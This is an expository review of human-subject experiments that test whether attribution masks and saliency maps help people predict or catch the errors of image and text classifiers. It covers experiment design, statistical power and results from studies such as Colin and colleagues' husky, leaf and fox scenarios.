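# Do attribution masks help people predict or correct a model's outputs? Experiments with human participants

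## What attribution masks are and what a task-based test asks of them

An attribution mask marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for a machine-learning model's output. These parts may be pixels in a photograph, words in a film review or column values in a table row. Some masks pick out whole regions, while others shade the input by degrees and are usually called heatmaps or saliency maps. Researchers developed attribution masks because people can learn almost nothing from looking at the inner workings of a neural network, which are a very long series of multiplications and additions.

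In a well-known example from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad image classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier labels a husky standing in snow "wolf", and the mask for that output highlights the snow.

Someone who sees the photograph, the label and the mask may well feel that the mistake now makes sense. A task-based test checks whether the mask also improves what they can do, by measuring a particular ability with and without it. For example, the mask might help them predict that the same dog on grass would get the label "husky", tell more reliably which of the classifier's other labels are wrong, or recognise that nobody should use this classifier at all.

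### Computing a mask

The algorithm behind a mask is an attribution method. Four of them give a fair picture of the main families.

The oldest idea uses gradients. An image classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, given an image $x$, and outputs the class with the highest score. The derivative of the "wolf" score with respect to a pixel measures how far a tiny change in that pixel would move the score, and plotting the derivatives for all pixels gives a map, $M_c(x)$. These maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that a person could not tell apart, and proposed averaging the fluctuations away. Their method adds random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to the image, computes the map, and repeats this $n$ times:

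$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i)$$

The SmoothGrad paper reports little further change beyond about 50 copies. Its evidence is visual, because there was no ground truth to compare with, so the case for SmoothGrad was largely that its maps look more coherent. A related method, Integrated Gradients, addresses a different weakness. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a derivative near zero, because the score has already levelled off.

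Grad-CAM works deeper inside the network. A convolutional network, the standard image classifier of the 2010s, passes an image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a small grid recording where in the image it responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. They average the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, add up the weighted maps, and set negative values to zero:

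$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For VGG-16, a common network of the time, this yields a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM's typical blobs look soft largely because of this stretching.

Perturbation methods change the input and watch the output. Extremal Perturbation, which Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, introduced, looks for a small region that is enough to sustain the output on its own. Let $\Phi$ be the class score and $m \otimes x$ the image with everything outside the mask $m$ blurred. For a given area $a$, the method searches among smooth masks of that size for the one with the highest score:

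$$m_a = \underset{m:\ \mathrm{area}(m)=a}{\mathrm{argmax}}\ \Phi(m \otimes x)$$

It repeats the search for several mask areas and keeps the smallest mask whose score reaches a threshold, which Fong and colleagues set at the score of the untouched image. In one of their porcupine examples, a region covering about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. They also describe a deletion version, which looks for the region whose removal lowers the score most.

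LIME, the method behind the husky example, needs no access to the network's interior. It divides the image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), greys out random selections of them, and records the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each altered copy $z$. It then fits a simple linear model with one weight per patch, minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2$$

where $z'$ lists which patches are present and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to copies close to the original. The patches with the largest weights, up to a fixed number, form the mask. As Ribeiro and colleagues concede, this cannot capture everything. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no list of present and absent patches will explain it.

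The same families of methods exist for text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that delete or replace words, take gradients, or fit local linear models to give each token (a word or part of a word) an importance score. Researchers have recently adapted these methods to language models that generate whole answers.

Highlighted snow therefore means something different under each method. Under SmoothGrad, it means slight changes to the snow pixels would move the "wolf" score. Under LIME, it means greying out the snow tends to lower the score. Under Extremal Perturbation, it means the snow would keep the score up if the dog were blurred away, though the dog might also keep it up without the snow. A viewer cannot tell from the picture which meaning applies, and the differences matter when someone asks what would happen if the snow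 were gone.

### From scores to a picture

Participants see attribution values only after they have been converted to colours, which is a further step away from the model. Smilkov and colleagues found this conversion "surprisingly nuanced". Gradients can be positive or negative, and a designer has to choose whether to show the sign or only the size. A few pixels often have far larger values than the rest, so without a cap (they suggest the 99th percentile) the map can be almost entirely black. Some methods multiply the map by the image, which gives crisper pictures, though part of the crispness may come from the photograph. Where the software encodes black as zero, multiplying also sets the map to zero at every black pixel, so a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted.

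Turning a graded map into a region requires a cut-off too. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the maximum when they drew boxes around objects. Masks can also be turned into graded maps. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, made their Extremal Perturbation displays by adding up four binary masks, covering 2.5, 5, 10 and 20% of the image, and smoothing the result. Their participants therefore saw a heatmap rather than the single smallest region that defines the method. After a pilot study, the same team dropped three other methods, including Integrated Gradients, because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Any experiment on masks partly tests such choices, so a poor result may reflect the display as much as the algorithm.

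### Levels of evaluation and kinds of task

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the field's usual terms for ways of testing explanations. *Application-grounded* evaluation has the intended users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses human participants, but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it and the experimenter can control more of it. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no participants and instead measures a computable proxy for an explanation's quality, such as how few features it uses.

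Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functional evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model being tested. Researchers have mostly skipped that step. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128 of them (0.7%) included some form of human study. Their keyword search will have missed some studies, but hardly enough to make such studies common.

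Three tasks recur in the experiments with people.

In *forward simulation*, a participant predicts what the model will output for a given input. The participant's simulation accuracy is the share of predictions that match the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that a match counts "regardless of the true output".

In *counterfactual simulation*, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an edited version of the input. For example, someone shown the husky mask might have to predict what the classifier would output if grass replaced the snow. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally had a harder task in mind, in which people say what they would need to change to get a desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, switched to prepared edits because these are easier to run at scale, and this report follows their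 usage.

In *error detection*, the participant sees the model's output and judges whether it is correct. Nguyen and colleagues showed people a photograph, a label and the classifier's confidence, with or without a heatmap, and asked whether the label was correct. The typical failure in this task is *overreliance*, which means accepting a wrong output. Participants can overrely on the model and still have high overall accuracy. The classifier in that study correctly labels about 73% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test collection, so someone who accepted every label on a representative sample would score about 73% without catching any mistakes. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people rely on an AI more whether or not it was right, and others in which overreliance fell.

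### Why a task, and which right answer

Asking people whether they find a mask helpful is much easier than testing them on a task, and their ratings can be informative. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 crowd workers visualisations from two networks that had made the same correct prediction, and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. The workers favoured the more accurate network, by 1.27 on average with a Grad-CAM variant and by 1.00 with an older method. These ratings don't show whether any of the workers could have predicted either network's output for the next image.

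Hase and Bansal directly tested the connection between ratings and prediction by having participants rate explanations from 1 to 7 and also do counterfactual simulation. For text, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. They acknowledge that the interval allows for a modest link, but it doesn't justify using ratings in place of the task.

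A task also needs a right answer, and for simulation that is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is wrong. For the husky in the snow, it is "wolf". Hase and Bansal's text classifier was correct on about 81% of its test reviews, so a person who judged every review in an ordinary sample perfectly, but knew nothing about the classifier, would reach about 81% simulation accuracy. If the experimenter chose items so that the model was wrong on half of them, the same person would score 50%. The tendency to solve the problem oneself instead of predicting the model's output seems to be general. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that language models standing in for participants do much the same, and that explanations change their predictions only a little.

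Detecting a model's errors, unlike predicting its output, depends on what is actually in the image. The snow helps a viewer reject "wolf" only because the viewer already knows that an animal in snow need not be a wolf. Suppose a classifier confuses two breeds of terrier and the mask covers the dog's face. Even if the mask is accurate about the classifier, a viewer who cannot tell the breeds apart cannot use it to spot the error. Good results on one task therefore do not show that a mask helps with the other.

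In a simulation test, an observer can predict a model's output without understanding anything if the explanation reveals that output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this *leakage* in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They studied explanations written in sentences, which usually leak; by their estimate, 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset and 97% in another leaked the answer. To adjust for leakage without treating these explanations as bad, they measured the gain in correct predictions over seeing the input alone, averaged it separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and took the mean of the two averages. Masks can leak too. LIME displays often include the model's predicted probability, as Hase and Bansal note, and a display that colours words by the class they support lets a participant answer by seeing which colour dominates.

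### Faithful to the model, usable by a person

*Faithfulness*, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short of the full model leaves something out. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at a mask, because anyone who could tell whether it was accurate would already understand the model and wouldn't need the mask.

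Measuring faithfulness by other means is hard too. Ribeiro and colleagues could do it for simple models restricted to at most ten features per prediction, where the right answer was known, and LIME recovered over 90% of those features. For a deep network, researchers usually test faithfulness indirectly, by removing the highlighted words to see whether the model's confidence falls, or by keeping only those words to see whether the output stays the same. But, as Sun notes, such edits can produce inputs unlike anything the model normally receives. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with maps made by covering patches of the image one at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.254, which was higher than for the alternatives they tried but still weak. Fong and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that some gradient-based methods give the same map regardless of which output they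 are supposed to explain, or even regardless of the network's parameters.

Success on a task does not show that a mask accurately describes what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the highlighted words and distrust the highlighted punctuation, so they detect errors better, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used. A milder version of this effect occurs whenever masks look slightly better on inputs the model gets right.

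Faithfulness does not guarantee success either. Sun found that highlights with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good indicators of whether a language model had drawn on the text supplied to it. When masks fail to help people in an experiment, the masks may have misrepresented the model, or the participants may have been unable to use accurate ones. Baer and colleagues separated these explanations by simulating both the data and the classifier, so that they knew exactly which stretch of each time series decided the output. They gave each of 200 participants highlights that overlapped with that stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55%. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted the outputs well above chance.

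## How to build an experiment that asks people to predict a model

Suppose people study a model's highlights and then predict 70% of its outputs correctly. They may have understood the model, but they may also have known the right answers to the task, improved with practice, or read the outputs off the highlights. Most design choices in a simulation experiment are meant to rule out one of the last three explanations.

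### Forward simulation, step by step

Researchers usually recruit participants online. For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid each $1.40 to spend five to eight minutes predicting the outputs of image classifiers. Workers had to pass a practice round and a quiz on the instructions. The test also included catch trials, images whose answers were still on the screen, and the researchers dropped anyone who got one wrong. Their three analyses cover 723 people in all.

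Strict screening affects whom the results describe. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) kept 340 people and excluded 300 who failed questions about how to read the display, so its findings describe the roughly half who understood it quickly. The timing of screening also matters. Baer and colleagues ran their comprehension check before assigning anyone to a group. Catch trials come after assignment, so if confusing highlights make more people fail them, the group that saw those highlights is left with more able members than the others.

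In the training phase, participants see inputs with the model's outputs, and some groups also see highlights. Colin and colleagues showed five images in each of three sessions. They left out the correct labels, which Hase and Bansal had included, because labels don't help people predict the model and might bias them. Baer and colleagues ran 20 trials in which participants guessed the output before seeing it. Participants saw far more outputs in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), where models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake and participants could edit each review and see how the output changed. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so a participant saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

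In the test phase, participants see new inputs and predict the model's outputs. Colin and colleagues used seven new images after each training session, and Baer and colleagues used 20 curves at the end. Each participant's score is their simulation accuracy.

Researchers then compare the scores of people who had highlights with those of people who did not. Most report the difference in percentage points, but Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy with highlights by the accuracy without them and combine the ratios from the three sessions. The same gain in percentage points produces a larger ratio when the baseline is low. An increase from 50% to 60% gives 1.20, while an increase from 80% to 90% gives about 1.13.

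### Counterfactual simulation

In Hase and Bansal's test, participants predicted the model's output for each edited input twice. They saw the original input, its correct label and the model's output for it in both rounds, but they saw the explanation of that output only in the second.

Software edited the film reviews by replacing a few words, usually no more than five, with words that occur in similar contexts. It edited the table rows by changing one to three values. It generated 10,000 variants of each input and randomly picked one, with equal chances of keeping or flipping the model's output, so someone who always answers "same as before" scores about 50%. Some variants are strange, such as a film "vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal kept them because a model also produces outputs for strange inputs.

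How the questions are edited can largely determine the result. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to edited yes/no questions after seeing its answer to each original question, first without and then with the model's written explanation. Across the seven kinds of edit, accuracy without explanations ranged from 36 to 82%, and it changed by −2 to +6 points once explanations were shown. Where an edit barely altered the question, many participants did well by repeating the original answer, so explanations could add little. Overall accuracy rose by 2 points, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations were sentences rather than masks, but the same problem can arise with masks. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two-phase comparison for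 attribution scores put into words.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues used the harder version of the counterfactual task that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. Participants had to change one value in a table row themselves to flip the model's output. Guessing does not give a score of 50% on this version, so its scores are not comparable with those from the other kind of counterfactual task.

### Four rules and the faults they remove

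Hase and Bansal set out four design rules in 2020, and said that no earlier simulation study had followed all of them.

Hase and Bansal's first rule is to keep the explained items separate from the test items, because the explanations can otherwise leak the answers. They found three earlier studies that had used the same items for both. A counterfactual test keeps the items separate by explaining the original input and testing people on an edited version.

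An experiment also needs a no-explanation baseline, in which people study the same examples and outputs without highlights, because examples alone can teach people a lot. When Colin and colleagues asked lay people to predict a leaf classifier's outputs, those who never saw highlights reached almost 79% accuracy by the third session. A researcher who compared the highlight group only with random guessing would have credited the highlights with most of that learning.

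The rule about balance concerns people who answer with the true label instead of predicting the model. Take a model with two possible outputs that is correct on a share $a$ of the test items, and a participant who picks the true label with probability $r$ on every item and knows nothing about the model. The participant matches the model when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{simulation accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-r)$$

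If a model is 90% accurate and a participant always names the true label, the participant will correctly predict the model's output on 90% of ordinary items and 50% of balanced ones, where the model is right half the time. On balanced items, the score is 50% for any value of $r$.

Highlights can also raise simulation accuracy without teaching people anything about the model, and balancing fixes this less obvious problem. Suppose the highlights only draw people's eyes to the relevant part of the input, so that they name the true label 95% of the time instead of 80%. Their simulation accuracy then rises from 74% to 86% on ordinary items, which looks like a clear success for the highlights, but stays at 50% on balanced items.

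Hase and Bansal balanced the two labels as well, with equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so always answering "positive" doesn't work either. This fills the test set with mistakes that users would rarely meet, so scores on it do not estimate how well people would predict the model on ordinary inputs. Finding enough mistakes can also be difficult. For one experiment, Colin and colleagues chose two species of fox because their classifier often confused them.

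The alternative is a task where outside knowledge doesn't help. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) had people make recommendations for invented aliens. Arora and colleagues chose fake hotel reviews partly because people can spot them only about 60% of the time. Baer and colleagues used artificial curves. Their simulated classifier was never wrong, so only the curves' unfamiliarity kept participants from using outside knowledge to predict its outputs.

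Finally, participants must answer every item. Some explanation methods produce rules that cover only a few inputs. If a rule applies to 10 of 100 test items and gives the right prediction for 9 of them, participants who can skip the other 90 items score 90%. If they have to guess those items, they score about 54%, which is a fairer measure of how much of the model they can predict. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) takes the opposite approach and scores only the edited inputs for which the explanation implies an answer. This measures how often explanations mislead, but explanations that rarely apply can still score high, so the paper measures generality separately.

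An experiment can force participants to choose an answer and still record how confident they are. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants chose which of two images would more strongly activate part of a network. They answered by clicking a confidence level from 1 to 3 beside their choice.

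### Whether to show highlights during the test

Researchers disagree about whether participants in a forward simulation test should see highlights on the test items. The argument for hiding them is that they can leak the model's output. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes the extreme case, an explainer that produces a full stop for every positive output and a comma for every negative one. Anyone who noticed the pattern would predict perfectly without understanding the model. A mask could similarly encode the output in the position or order of its highlighted pixels. The paper also questions whether the averaging Hase and colleagues use to adjust for leakage solves the problem.

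But hiding the highlights changes what the experiment measures. Participants have to work out a general rule from a few examples, remember it, and apply it unaided. Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16 examples and could not look back at them, and some said they found it hard to retain what they had learned. In ordinary use, the software displays a mask next to each output, so nobody has to memorise them. If hidden highlights fail to help, they may have been uninformative, or people may have been unable to work out a rule from 16 of them.

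Bin Rawshan and colleagues measured the effect of hiding an explanation by testing the same people with it on screen and without it. The explanations were a small decision tree or a list of weights, and both kinds described the whole model rather than one input. People predicted a mushroom classifier's outputs with 78.7% accuracy when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they could not. For a wine classifier, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Whether explanations stay visible can therefore affect which format looks better. The tree beat the weights on mushrooms when explanations were visible (78.7% to 65.6%), while the weights beat the tree on wines when explanations were hidden (72.3% to 63.9%).

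Experimenters have reduced the load on participants' memory in two ways without showing highlights on the test items. Colin and colleagues kept the session's five training examples on screen during the test, in a reference panel. Arora and colleagues interleaved the phases, with one test review after every two training reviews. Neither team ran a version without its change, so nobody knows how much either one helps. Memory is probably not the only difficulty, since highlights did not improve prediction in Arora and colleagues' study even with interleaving.

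Baer and colleagues showed highlights during the test without leaking the output. Their classifier's output depended on whether a certain stretch of the curve was a peak or a valley. The highlights marked that stretch, but its position was unrelated to the output, so participants still had to read the curve. With a real model instead of a simulated one, a separate group could predict outputs from the masks alone. If they beat chance, the masks leak information about the output. Hase and colleagues do much the same for written explanations, with a language model in place of the people.

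### The same people twice, or separate groups

Hase and Bansal tested each participant on the same items before and after showing them explanations. People differ a lot in how well they predict models, and comparing each person with themselves removes those differences. The researchers had little alternative with only 32 participants spread over ten combinations of dataset and method.

The weakness is that the round with explanations always came second. By the second round, participants had studied the training examples twice and had thought about every test item once. That could raise scores without any explanation, and tiredness could lower them. Colin and colleagues therefore seem right to disagree with Hase and Bansal's claim that any improvement can come only from the explanations. Hase and Bansal checked that regression to the mean (the tendency of unusually low first scores to be followed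 by higher ones) had not produced their main results, but this did not rule out an effect of practice. The same objection applies to Hong and Roth's 2-point gain.

Reversing the order of the rounds for half the participants, the usual way to handle order effects, works badly here because people who have seen the highlights cannot forget them. Similarly, the trials without explanations in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study cannot replace a no-explanation baseline, because the participants had seen the tree or the weights on other trials. A better control would be an extra group that does both rounds without explanations, which would show how much people gain from repetition alone. Hase and Bansal had no such group, but practice should have affected their five explanation methods about equally, so their comparisons between methods are more reliable than their estimates of whether any one method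 helps.

Colin and colleagues assigned each participant to only one condition, so one condition could not affect a participant's answers in another. Researchers can also test a new attribution method years later and compare it with the old results, provided they use the same items and recruit similar people. However, differences between people add noise to every comparison, so the experiment needs many more participants.

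### Placebo highlights

A group that sees highlights may predict a model better than a group that doesn't for two reasons. The highlights may contain information about the model, but they also give people something colourful to look at, which may make them study the images longer or take the task more seriously. To separate the two effects, Colin and colleagues added a third group, who saw a placebo: a map of the visually conspicuous parts of each image, which an algorithm computes without using the classifier. Comparing real highlights with the placebo isolates the effect of their content, and comparing the placebo with no highlights isolates the effect of seeing any highlights at all.

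All three groups are necessary because a placebo can itself change how well people predict. It can draw attention to the wrong place and make their predictions worse, so real highlights could beat the placebo without being any better than no highlights. A placebo that marks the most conspicuous thing in a photograph can also be informative by accident, if that thing is the animal and the classifier relies on the animal.

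A placebo should also look like the real thing, or participants may discount it. Baer and colleagues did this well by shifting the correct region sideways to make their less accurate highlights, then drawing the heatmap as usual, which kept the colour, size and smoothness the same. But they had no group without highlights, so when people who saw badly misplaced highlights scored near chance, they could not tell whether the highlights had misled people or merely failed to help.

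### Participants, items and sample size

If 50 people each answer 20 items, the 1,000 answers are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others and some items are easier. Ignoring the differences between people will make the results look more certain than they are, and researchers who ignore the differences between items may mistake a quirk of those 20 images for a general effect.

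Hase and Bansal used a bootstrap to account for variation among both participants and items. They drew random samples of participants and items from their data, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the effect. They did this many times to see how much the effect varied. The intervals were wide because everyone within a dataset saw the same items. For the five methods on each dataset, they extended between 8.6 and 13.3 points on either side of the estimate.

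Arora and colleagues spread the risk over more items instead. They divided participants into five cohorts with different test reviews and fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates the effect of interest from random variation between groups:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{treatment}} + \alpha_{\text{cohort}}$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $\beta_{\text{treatment}}$ is the effect of a given kind of highlight, and $\alpha_{\text{cohort}}$ accounts for chance differences in how hard each cohort's reviews were. The formula has no term for the individual participant, though Bin Rawshan and colleagues' model has one.

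The number of test items also affects how precisely the experiment measures each person's accuracy. If someone would predict 65% of a model's outputs correctly in the long run, their score on $n$ items will vary by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35 / n}$, which is 18 percentage points for 7 items and 11 for 20.

Power is the chance that an experiment detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Baer and colleagues planned for 80% power with 50 people per group. They needed a guess at how widely scores would vary, and assumed that they would fall evenly between 35 and 95%, which gives a standard deviation of $0.60/\sqrt{12} = 0.173$. The smallest difference they could reliably detect was then

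$$(1.645 + 0.842) \times 0.173 \times \sqrt{2/50} \approx 0.086$$

or 8.6 percentage points. The 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.842 is the extra distance required for 80% power. With the same spread of scores, 30 people per group, the number Colin and colleagues used, could detect a difference of about 11 points. Detecting 5 points would take about 148 people per group.

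The guessed standard deviation was too low for the most important comparison, between fully correct and 85% correct highlights. Only some participants learned to predict from fully correct highlights, which raised the standard deviation in that group to 0.237. The comparison could therefore reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, and the result was inconclusive.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

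When an experiment finds no significant effect, it may be because there is none or because the experiment was too small to detect it. To tell these apart, a researcher has to decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Baer and colleagues set this margin at 10 percentage points, which is two extra errors in 20 trials. They ran two tests on each pair of groups. One was an ordinary test of whether less accurate highlights reduced simulation accuracy. The other was a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a reduction as large as the margin. The two results can combine in four ways:

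| | Reduction of 10 points ruled out | Reduction of 10 points not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduction detected** | Small but detectable | Meaningful reduction |
| **No reduction detected** | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

The label "meaningful reduction" is loose because it includes cases where the best estimate is a reduction of less than 10 points but the data can't rule out one of 10 or more. With 50 people per group and the planned standard deviation, the non-inferiority test had an 89% chance of ruling out a 10-point reduction if the true difference was close to zero.

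To show that highlights do not help, a researcher needs the whole interval for the gain to fall below the margin. Few null results in this field would meet this standard. Hase and Bansal, for example, estimated that LIME changed accuracy on film reviews by 1.0 point, give or take 9.6, so the true gain could be more than 10 points.

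## Experiments on predicting image classifiers

How much highlights help people predict an image classifier's outputs seems to depend heavily on the classifier. Colin and colleagues tested three classifiers with the same procedure. The best highlights raised the accuracy of people's predictions by about 21 percentage points for one classifier and about 10 for another, but did not raise it for the third.

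### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The first scenario used a new version of the biased husky classifier. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves into two plant families, Betulaceae (the birch family) and Celastraceae (the spindle family). Colin and colleagues picked families that can't be told apart by leaf shape, so that participants would need finer features, such as the veins or the leaf's edge. The third scenario used ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, on kit foxes and red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, the classifier was right on half of the images, so knowing the animals did not help participants predict its answers. Colin and colleagues did not control for prior knowledge of leaves, because they expected no botanists among their participants.

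Each scenario had eight groups of about 30 people. One group saw no highlights, one saw the placebo, and the other six each saw highlights from a different attribution method. The methods were Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, Gradient × Input (the gradient map multiplied by the image) and Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls. Everyone completed the three training and test sessions described earlier, with 15 training images in all.

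Colin and colleagues call their ratio of accuracy with highlights to accuracy without them *Utility*. They describe the overall score as the area under the curve of these ratios, and the published scores match the plain average over the three sessions. For Grad-CAM on the huskies, that gives

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{77.6}{55.7} + \frac{85.7}{66.2} + \frac{84.1}{62.9}\right) = \frac{1.39 + 1.29 + 1.34}{3} \approx 1.34$$

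so people who had studied Grad-CAM maps made about a third more correct predictions. The table gives simulation accuracy averaged over the sessions, with Utility in brackets. Bold marks the methods that did significantly better than no highlights.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
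| Plain gradients | 65.6% (1.06) | **84.8% (1.13)** | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | **83.4% (1.11)** | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0% (1.20)** | **85.0% (1.13)** | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5% (1.34)** | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| Occlusion | **74.9% (1.22)** | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |

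SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in two scenarios. Plain gradients were close to useless on the huskies but among the best methods on the leaves. Colin and colleagues explain this by the size of the features. They suggest that a speckled gradient map breaks a broad patch of snow into scattered dots, while Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to pick out a leaf vein. Their explanation is plausible for the huskies, where the methods differed by up to 17 points. On the leaves, Grad-CAM was only about 2 points behind SmoothGrad, and groups of 30 are far too small to establish a difference of that size.

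The gain on the leaves may also have occurred because highlights on a leaf's edge taught people to tell the two families apart. Anyone who can do that will predict a reasonably accurate classifier well, even if they rely on a different feature than the classifier does. The husky result does not have this problem, because half of the outputs were wrong.

### Where, but not what

None of the six methods helped on the foxes. The best method only equalled the no-highlights group, and the other five fell below it, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

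Colin and colleagues found that neither the maps' faithfulness scores nor their visual complexity explained the result. They suspect the problem is that a mask shows where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. For the husky, the location is enough because people can see that the highlighted area is snow. But both fox species have ears, and highlighting an ear doesn't show whether the classifier responds to its shape, size or colour.

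To test this, they took patches from the regions each method highlighted and used LPIPS to measure how similar the two classes' patches looked. LPIPS compares images by their features inside a neural network and approximates human judgements of similarity. Utility was lower when the patches were more alike. All six methods had high similarity scores on the foxes.

The evidence is a correlation across three scenarios that differ in many other ways. One rule, that snow means wolf, predicts most of the husky classifier's outputs. Nobody knows whether the fox outputs follow any rule that people could learn from 15 images. People who saw no highlights did not learn one, and scored between 59 and 62% in all three sessions, while their counterparts in the leaf scenario improved from 70 to 79%. The highlights may have failed because there was no simple rule for them to reveal.

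The individual scores fit the hypothesis less well than the overall trend does. Colin and colleagues suggest that masks might stop being useful above some level of similarity. But Integrated Gradients significantly improved prediction on the leaves, where it scored 0.411, higher than any method on the foxes (0.378 to 0.410). The trend is very strong among the husky maps, where Grad-CAM was both the least similar (0.241) and the most useful, but that may have a simpler cause. This classifier relies on the background, and snow and grass look nothing alike, so a method that correctly highlights the background gets a low similarity score. The score would then partly measure whether the highlights were in the right place. A more direct test would keep the foxes, add the missing information in words or drawings, and see whether predictions improve.

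Colin and colleagues also conclude from the placebo group that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their data only partly support this. The placebo group scored 3 points below the no-highlights group on the huskies and 4 points below on the foxes, but 1.6 points above on the leaves. The fox deficit came mostly from the last session, when the placebo group dropped to 48.5%, and the eight fox groups did not differ significantly overall. For the huskies, the paper reports no significant difference between the placebo and no-highlights groups.

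### Predicting the model's mistakes

People's own knowledge misleads them when the model is wrong, as it was for half of the fox outputs. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) tested only wrong outputs. They showed crowd workers an ImageNet photograph with its correct label, told them that an algorithm had mislabelled it, and asked which of five labels the algorithm had chosen. In one condition, workers also saw five maps of the photograph side by side: a Grad-CAM map, a SmoothGrad map and three Extremal Perturbation masks that kept 20, 40 and 50% of the image.

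The maps made people worse at this. Workers picked the right label 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. In that first experiment the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. Shen and Huang then repeated it with the same 200 photographs in both conditions and no worker in more than one. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without. They had also sorted the photographs by the apparent cause of the mistake, and the results of the repeat break down as follows:

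| Apparent cause of the mistake | Photographs | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| Classifier labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| The two classes look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| Classifier went by the surroundings | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| ImageNet's own label was wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Nearly all of the overall drop comes from the look-alikes, where the design is also weakest. Shen and Huang drew the four other options at random from ImageNet's 1,000 labels. About 120 of these are dog breeds, so if the classifier mistook one breed for another, the random options would include no other dog about 60% of the time. For most other objects, they would be even less likely to include a second look-alike. Workers could therefore do well by choosing the label that best fit the photograph, without thinking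 about the classifier.

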